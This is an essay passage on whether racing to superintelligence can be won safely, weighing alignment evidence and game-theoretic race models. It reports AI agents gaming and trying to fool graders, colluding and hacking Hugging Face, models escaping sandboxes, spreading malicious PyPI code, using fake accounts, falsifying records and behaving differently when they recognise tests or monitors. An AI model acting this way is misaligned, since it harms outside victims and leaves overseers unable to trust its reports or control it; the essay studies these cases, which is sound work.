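It matters whether AI speeds up alignment or capability research more. If it speeds up both equally, the order in which they finish does not change, but if it speeds up only capability research, even the fifteen-year case goes from safe to unsafe.

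OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. The evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that alignment research will benefit as much as capability research. AI is improving fastest at work that a computer can check, which includes much capability research, because a computer can measure whether a model scores higher on a test. Alignment research often requires judgement about whether a result means what it appears to mean. It also includes designing tests of AI, a task on which METR found the models' work useless. A misaligned automated researcher may also produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong.

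### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches models to follow their grader when its preferences conflict with those of users or developers. These preferences usually coincide, so watching a model's behaviour would not have shown whose it was following. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

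One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 per cent and 9 per cent. As training went on, the model's honesty came to depend much more on which behaviour it had learned the grader rewarded.

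In a second experiment, the researchers set up conflicts over small matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, on 14 coding tests. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. This is evidence against the idea that the late version had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

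This is good evidence that training can produce the kind of unintended goal that the no-winner argument predicts. It also suggests why the problem could be hard to fix. If developers penalise a model for dishonesty, it may learn only that this particular grader marks down dishonesty. But the versions of o3 in the study had received no safety training, so the percentages don't estimate how released models behave. Seeking high scores is also different from seeking power. People can steer a system that seeks a grader's approval as long as they control the grader, but the system becomes dangerous when it can deceive the grader or take it over.

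### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents built on several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Although nobody had told them to, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

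The agents mainly aimed to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had found them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader so that they could fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack could not have raised their scores.

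Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A team at the company had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board. The company's investigation found that attempts to get round restrictions had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot", paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

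### From the incident to superintelligence

The incident makes the early steps of the argument more believable. Training that rewarded results produced agents that pursued a score against the wishes of the people who built them. Some also began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, whether or not their own tasks needed them. Proponents predict this kind of behaviour because resources are useful for many goals.

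Some agents, however, accepted being shut down if it helped the group cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, describes how they deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others. A system could show the same disregard for itself and still resist people who tried to stop the whole group, but these agents had not set out to take control from anyone. They were trying to pass a test, which is very different from having a lasting ambition to control the world.

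OpenAI stopped the agents, locked away the model mainly responsible and repaired its systems, so this was not a full loss of control. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the grader. Agents trying to hide from people might have been much harder to find.

OpenAI believes that its ordinary precautions would have made a large difference. In later tests, the instructions and software used in its public products made the main kind of misbehaviour more than a hundred times rarer. Its monitoring system, which was not running on the original tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the incident shows carelessness at least as much as it shows that alignment is hard. But these are the company's own findings, made in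 hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work. A more capable system might also evade precautions that would have stopped these agents.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make every failure worse. A more capable agent might have realised that its cheating had already succeeded and left Hugging Face alone. It would have done less damage without being any more honest. We therefore can't predict how more powerful agents would behave simply by extrapolating from the July agents.

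The incident also bears on the claim that there will be no second attempt, because OpenAI did get one. It is now training its models to recognise impossible tasks and stop safely. Gradual progress is supposed to make superintelligence safer by allowing this kind of correction. The new training will help only if it changes what the models are trying to do, and Højmark and colleagues give reasons to fear that it could merely teach them what graders now look for. To find out, researchers would need to know what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models and reproduce what happened. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

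## The case that alignment is manageable

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by looking for the cause and changing how it trains its models, which is how engineers deal with most faults. Many people who think a state could win the race safely expect the same approach to work for alignment. Others expect AI to do most of the alignment research, or doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon, if ever.

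### Correcting failures as they appear

These optimists expect capabilities to keep growing gradually, so developers can correct each model's faults before building the next. Companies already release new models every few months. At that pace, developers would reach superintelligence after dozens of rounds of correction, and the last model they tested beforehand would be only slightly weaker.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early case for this optimism in "AI is easy to control", an essay published in November 2023. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a more pessimistic researcher (Byrnes, 2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Their main point was that developers can read and alter every value inside a neural network and run it thousands of times in situations of their choosing, which nobody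 can do with another person's brain. Parents have much cruder tools, yet they usually manage to raise decent children. Belrose and Pope also argued that training adjusts the whole network towards better performance, so it should tend to remove a secret plan that doesn't help with the task.

Pope has also written an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour does not carry over. The scenario is modelled on human evolution, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope argues that humans made this leap by passing knowledge between generations, which earlier animals could barely do. AI systems already learn from humanity's accumulated knowledge, so Pope concludes that they will not make a similar leap. The essay won a $50,000 prize in 2023, according to Oregon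 State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Byrnes objects that the brain does not necessarily erase a secret desire, even if a person goes years without acting on it. The o3 experiments suggest another weakness in Belrose and Pope's argument, which applies to motives that are useless for the task. But working out what the grader will reward is useful, and training made o3 more responsive to that.

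The best recent evidence for trial and correction comes from a serious failure, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems in four incidents. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

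Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the exercise with different evidence. Making the internet look more real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning".

The company then rebuilt the exercise as a genuine simulation and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. When researchers added more alignment training, biased reasoning also fell on a test they had kept out of training, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to pass particular exercises.

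Here Anthropic reproduced a failure, measured it and found training that reduces it, as the optimists predict. But it could not find a single root cause, and a model that does serious harm in three runs out of ten still needs a great deal of correction. The company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so the correction came only after the models had attacked real targets. Correcting a fault afterwards is tolerable when the damage is a break-in, but would not be if the first clear sign of the fault were a disaster, so optimists have to assume that the early signs will be small.

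In the same assessment, Anthropic says that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Someone can believe that trial and correction works and still think that a race would not leave enough time for it.

### Better results from newer models

Optimists can also cite Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose barriers it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

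That is more than a twelvefold improvement, but much of it reflects how badly Mythos 5 behaved. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, scored 3.3 per cent, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's September assessment had described Mythos 5 as an outlier on tests of related behaviour. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether each new model is safer than the last.

Evidence from real use is in some ways more reassuring. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety restrictions, or starting other agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. The company found no sign of long-term deception or of attempts to evade oversight.

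A rate that low could still mean thousands of cases among a hundred million responses, and monitoring finds only the cases that monitors can recognise. At this time, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews such safety reports in detail, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the later Mythos 5.2. But he also calls borderline ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. The rating therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who distrusts the company's judgement.

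### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to all these test results is that the model may know it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

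The figure measures only whether the model thought it might be in a test, and a model may think so without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not publish how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount the good results.

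A small experiment gives an idea of how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the extra line | Took the shortcut with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
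| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Even without the hint, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor. The rate fell from 57 to 34 per cent, which is the true improvement as far as this one task can show. But a tester whose models all recognised the test would have seen cheating fall from 53 to 7 per cent and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how honest testing could mislead developers about their progress.

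Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI found this problem in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 an exercise with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. A defender might say that if it believed this, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

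Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this defence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found it weak. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

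Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had realised they were being evaluated. If two organisations with this much access to the models cannot agree, a government relying on published scores is very unlikely to settle the question.

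More realistic tests would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI simulated work inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The earlier models they tried could not reliably tell the simulations from real use. Testers will have to keep making simulations more convincing as models get better at spotting them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. But for a superintelligence, this would work only if people could still withdraw the system after the first stage.

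### Looking inside the model

Developers could worry less about test awareness if they could read a model's aims directly. At present they mostly rely on watching what a model does and reading its written reasoning, and both are becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI monitor a model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so steps that a monitor would have read now happen inside the network.

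Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how a neural network works, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

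The PyPI case shows roughly how much the tools can contribute. Investigators wanted to know whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Its internal activity "weakly suggested" that in some cases it was less sure than it claimed. This was useful alongside the other experiments, but weak evidence on its own.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. An optimist can fairly say that partial tools are already helping, and that engineers often make machines safe without a complete theory of them. But existing tools would not let a state inspect a superintelligence's goals before switching it on.

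### Letting AI do the alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It dissolved the team the following year but kept the idea, and now hopes that its planned automated AI researcher will also work on alignment.

People would only have to align a system about as good at research as they are, while they could still check its work, rather than align a superintelligence directly. That system would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next. Thousands of copies could work around the clock, so decades of research might fit into a year or two. Some of the results would also be easier to check than to produce. For example, if experimenters hide a bad goal in a model, they can easily tell whether a new method developed by the AI finds it.

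AI already does some safety work on a scale that people could not manage. To check for other incidents like the PyPI attack, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic needed this search because an earlier one, also done by AI, had overlooked a set of transcripts that included one of the four.

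AI checkers can also fail in less obvious ways. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the PyPI attack. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage and recklessness, missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's monitors for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, which suggests that AI can supervise AI provided it does not simply accept the other system's explanation. That is harder to arrange in research, where an explanation is often what the system has been asked to produce.

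UK AISI warns that if AI systems misbehave while doing safety research, later models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of aligning the next one properly, and nobody repairs mistakes. The chance that ten steps in a row succeed is then about 60 per cent. Later systems might improve those odds by correcting earlier errors, but a misaligned system might not want to correct the error that produced it.

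People are still needed to judge the models' work. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. According to Anthropic's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises. For example, it cited studies of only superficial relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A human supervisor can catch such errors one at a time, but supervisors would become the bottleneck if thousands of copies were producing plausible papers.

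### Whether superintelligence will come quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI research will speed up so dramatically. "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) disputes the idea that AI able to improve itself would soon become vastly more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues, who take that possibility seriously, call the paper perhaps one of the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad thinks believers assume very fast growth without enough evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process can go only as fast as its slowest step, and computing power and energy are limited. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced much smaller increases in what computers can do.

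A calculation shows how much depends on the first of these points. Suppose every doubling of AI's capability doubles the speed of AI research, the first doubling takes a year, and each doubling requires *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last.

| Extra research needed for each doubling | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
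|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and about 7 months | Just under 4 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months each | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18 and 27 months | About 113 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable, on whatever measure is being doubled. Whether that takes four years or a century depends on whether *k* is below or above 2, and nobody has been able to observe *k* for AI that does most of its own research. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests that *k* is greater than 1, which is not enough to rule out an explosion. People who expect an explosion can't establish it by arguing that faster researchers would build still faster researchers, because that is true in every row of the table.

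Recent progress does not settle the question either. METR's time horizons are growing much faster than a sceptic would probably have predicted a few years ago, but companies have also been spending far more on computing power. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite gave at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

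Political scientist James Fearon, who questioned whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, also doubts that it would give a state overwhelming power. In his 2025 essay for RAND's collection, he argued that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A state would also still have to procure and manufacture any new weapon, however brilliant its design.

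Rendall and colleagues compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how human beings might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust any list of things a superintelligence could not do, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular feat is possible. Factories take time to build, even if a superintelligence designs them. Fearon's point is mainly about winning a war between states. An uncontrolled system might not need to destroy missile submarines if it could persuade people to give it what it wanted, as happens in AI 2027.

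Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more moderate position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They accept that AI might automate AI research but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers can be checked and open-ended ones. Mythos 5.2 completed a task of the first kind when, according to Anthropic's announcement, it produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

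Slow adoption would give governments more time to notice problems and strengthen their defences, which is the kind of preparation Kapoor and colleagues recommend. It offers less protection against an accident inside an AI company, because the company can start using a new model in its own research within days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's internal tests, so the attack did not depend on wider adoption.

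### Which premise each argument denies

Supporters of trial and correction and supporters of automated alignment research both reject the first premise, that a state racing to superintelligence will probably build a system it cannot control. The first group thinks developers will find and fix bad goals before it is too late. The second can accept that present methods are inadequate, because they expect better ones to arrive in time. Thorstad, and Kapoor and colleagues, also give reasons to think there may be more time.

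Fearon's argument affects the second premise, that loss of control harms the builder as much as its rivals. If no AI could overpower a nuclear-armed state, a failure might do great damage to one country without destroying others. But that limit on AI's power would also remove the main reason to race. If superintelligence never arrives, which Thorstad considers possible, no one can win the race to build it.

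These arguments are all consistent with the third premise, that catastrophe is worse for the builder than coming second. They also do not refute the conditional version of the no-winner argument, which does not depend on a prediction that alignment will fail.

Several kinds of evidence could bring the sides closer together:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can correct failures in time | Fixes from weaker models still work in stronger ones, in real use as well as in tests | New models keep causing serious incidents that checks before release did not predict |
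| AI can do the alignment research | AI researchers reliably find bad goals that experimenters have hidden, and their other results survive human checking | AI speeds up capability research much more than alignment research, or produces convincing work that turns out to be wrong |
| Superintelligence will come slowly | Each advance takes longer even as AI does more of the research | Advances come faster as AI takes over, including on open-ended tasks |
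| Superintelligence could not overpower a nuclear power | Defences hold up in exercises against the best available AI | AI finds ways past defences that experts had thought secure |

Outsiders could test the first claim fairly soon. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish a forecast of how often the model will seriously misbehave, and independent investigators would later compare the forecast with what happened. A run of accurate forecasts for increasingly capable models would be much better evidence than a low rate of misbehaviour on a test that the model may have recognised as a test.

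Even a long record of accurate forecasts would cover only systems that people could still stop. Optimists expect a superintelligence to be similar enough to the models just before it for that record to be a good guide. Pessimists think a system might behave well only until it no longer had to, in which case its record would look just as good as an aligned system's right up to the failure.

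## Whether racing makes alignment failure more likely

Developers need time to correct each model's faults before building the next, and critics of racing expect competition to take away much of that time. If they are right, racing is itself a cause of alignment failure, as the strong version of the no-winner argument requires. The size of the effect also matters, because a government would have little reason to hold back if racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 11 per cent, but a very good reason if the chance rose to 50 per cent.

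### How haste could weaken safety

A race most directly harms alignment research by leaving less time for it. If competition brings superintelligence forward by three years, researchers have three fewer years to work. Hiring more of them makes up for only part of the loss, because some work has to happen in sequence. For example, learning how a model behaves after six months of public use takes at least six months.

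It is hard to say how much a race between states would shorten this time, because American AI companies already compete fiercely with one another and would do so even if China had no AI industry. A race between states would shorten it only to the extent that governments speed up development further, through funding, lighter regulation or a programme like the Manhattan Project.

A race may also draw money and staff away from safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, complained when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. But a race also attracts investment, so safety research can grow even as its share of resources shrinks. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and the other 90 work on making its systems more powerful. If a race triples the staff and halves the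 share working on safety, the company gains 5 safety researchers and 195 people working on more powerful systems. This helps safety only if the extra safety researchers contribute more than is lost by having less time to solve alignment.

Rendall and colleagues expect racing states to be secretive, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking a project's safety claims, and a project that discovered a dangerous fault might not warn its rival.

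Rivals who distrust each other will also find it harder to do safety research together. Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed slowing AI down, but it also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment for making them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese government responded to the hostile request about ch, chips and equipment. Some cooperation continues, however. The White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

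Finally, the least cautious developer may determine the risk for everyone. Suppose five developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

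Competition makes alignment failure more likely when cautious developers decide that waiting is pointless. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expects AI to match Liu's own specialist programming within a year. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu says slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would develop anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." A developer worried about safety could reason the same way, though Liu was mourning a craft rather than predicting loss of control.

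### A model of the race

Armstrong and colleagues modelled how far rivalry could reduce safety if every team behaved rationally. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

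A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, teams do not care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out anything higher, such as the attitude of someone who would rather be destroyed by an American AI than a Chinese one.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. Team A's capability is 1.4 and Team B's is 1.1.

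If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose total safety. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the cut is not worth making. With both teams at total safety, Team A wins and there is no disaster.

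If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and Team B chooses 0.55. Team A wins with a score of 0.7 to 0.55, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Weaker teams take more risk because they are less likely to win without it.

If both teams know both capabilities, Team A has to worry about a rival just behind it. If Team A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.9, and Team B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2. Team B would do so because it regards defeat as a disaster and prefers a small chance of success. Team A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. Team B could then tie only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster and gain it nothing. Team A wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

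The same knowledge would have made the race safer if Team B had been far behind. With a capability of 0.2, Team B could not have won even by taking no precautions, so Team A could have chosen total safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The model's formulas give the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

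| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same as the first row, with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The same as the first row, with maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer because losing is less painful. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. A lower maximum capability also makes the race more dangerous, because the teams are closer together and skimping on safety is more likely to decide the result.

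Surprisingly, complete ignorance of capabilities is never worse than the alternatives, and in the first two rows the race is most dangerous when every team knows every team's capabilities. Knowledge increases the danger when teams are close and reduces it when they are far apart, and on average the increase is larger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that secrecy about capabilities might sometimes help, although it would also make trust harder to build.

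Some secrecy is still unsafe. Knowing a rival's capabilities can tempt a team to cut corners on safety, but everyone benefits from knowing how the rival fixed a dangerous fault. A government could in principle keep capabilities secret while sharing such fixes, but this would be difficult in practice because a safety report on a model usually reveals something about what the model can do.

Nobody has measured enmity or *µ* for the United States and China, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that any team can have total safety if it accepts a delay. Teams that did not care who won would always accept it, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think present methods do not offer total safety at any speed. The model supports the claim that racing adds danger, but it does not show how dangerous superintelligence would be without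 a race.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed two of the model's assumptions and found that knowledge is often less dangerous than in the original model. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so a team slightly behind may still win. Emery-Xu and colleagues added a measure of "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by more.

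Learning about a rival can lead states that are close in capability to compete harder and neglect safety, but it can also lead states that are far apart to relax. The first effect is stronger in a very decisive race, as in the original model. When luck plays a larger part, most states gain little by neglecting safety, and those that know they are far apart can be careful. A state that knows only its own capability can never be sure that it is far ahead or far behind, so it keeps taking risks. These less decisive races are therefore safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

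The other change was to count the loser's precautions, not only the winner's, because a country that comes second could also release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more. The loser tends to be the weaker side, which takes more risks, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

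*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also covers the side that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing side is not very capable, the trailing side uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Hostility therefore matters in both models, and governments can influence it, though they can't do much about how much scientific research depends on luck.

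Whether openness would help the United States and China depends on what decides the race. If progress comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, then chips largely decide the race, and the country with more of them is well ahead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. If progress depends on new ideas, the countries may be much closer, because the American lead in research is probably a matter of months. Two governments with the same facts could therefore disagree about whether their race was close.

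These models all assume calculating states, but people seem to behave in a broadly similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on how their rivals had behaved. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found that participants' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later choices. Participants did become more careful when the risk to themselves was high, which is encouraging if leaders believe that a misaligned superintelligence would harm their own country. But some unsafe development continued even then, and the game did not put anyone's country at risk.

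### What has happened at AI companies

Competition has probably shortened some safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for one tester of GPT-4. People familiar with the work thought the tests had become less thorough as the company hurried to stay ahead. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may also be true.

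In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make one only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Time, it dropped a promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, and one of its founders said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly.

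These two policy changes are the best evidence here, because each company named its competitors' behaviour as a reason for weakening its own commitment. Armstrong and colleagues' model would also predict such changes. They do not show that either company then released a more dangerous AI model than it otherwise would have, and they concern competition between companies, most of them American. For states, the clearest sign is that the Trump administration has cited the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

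Competition can also spread good practice. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that rivals had copied Anthropic's safety policy within months. He calls this a "race to the top" and describes one way it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks people who chose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in adopting it. This is a developer's account of its own good influence, and Anthropic later weakened one of the policies that rivals imitated. Amodei also admits that although a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, leading speeds up the whole field.

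Competition does not always prevent a company from pausing. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, although its rivals had not paused theirs. But a delay is much easier to justify after a public failure like this one than when a company only suspects a problem.

A more basic objection is that safety may not slow AI development much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws proposed so far would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If the United States could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large under those laws. This is a good answer to the claim that modest rules would lose the race, and it leaves racing states little excuse for skipping cheap precautions. But the objection doesn't hold if alignment turns out to need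 an extra year or two of research, because competition is most likely to make states skip precautions that delay them that much.

### Spending a lead on safety

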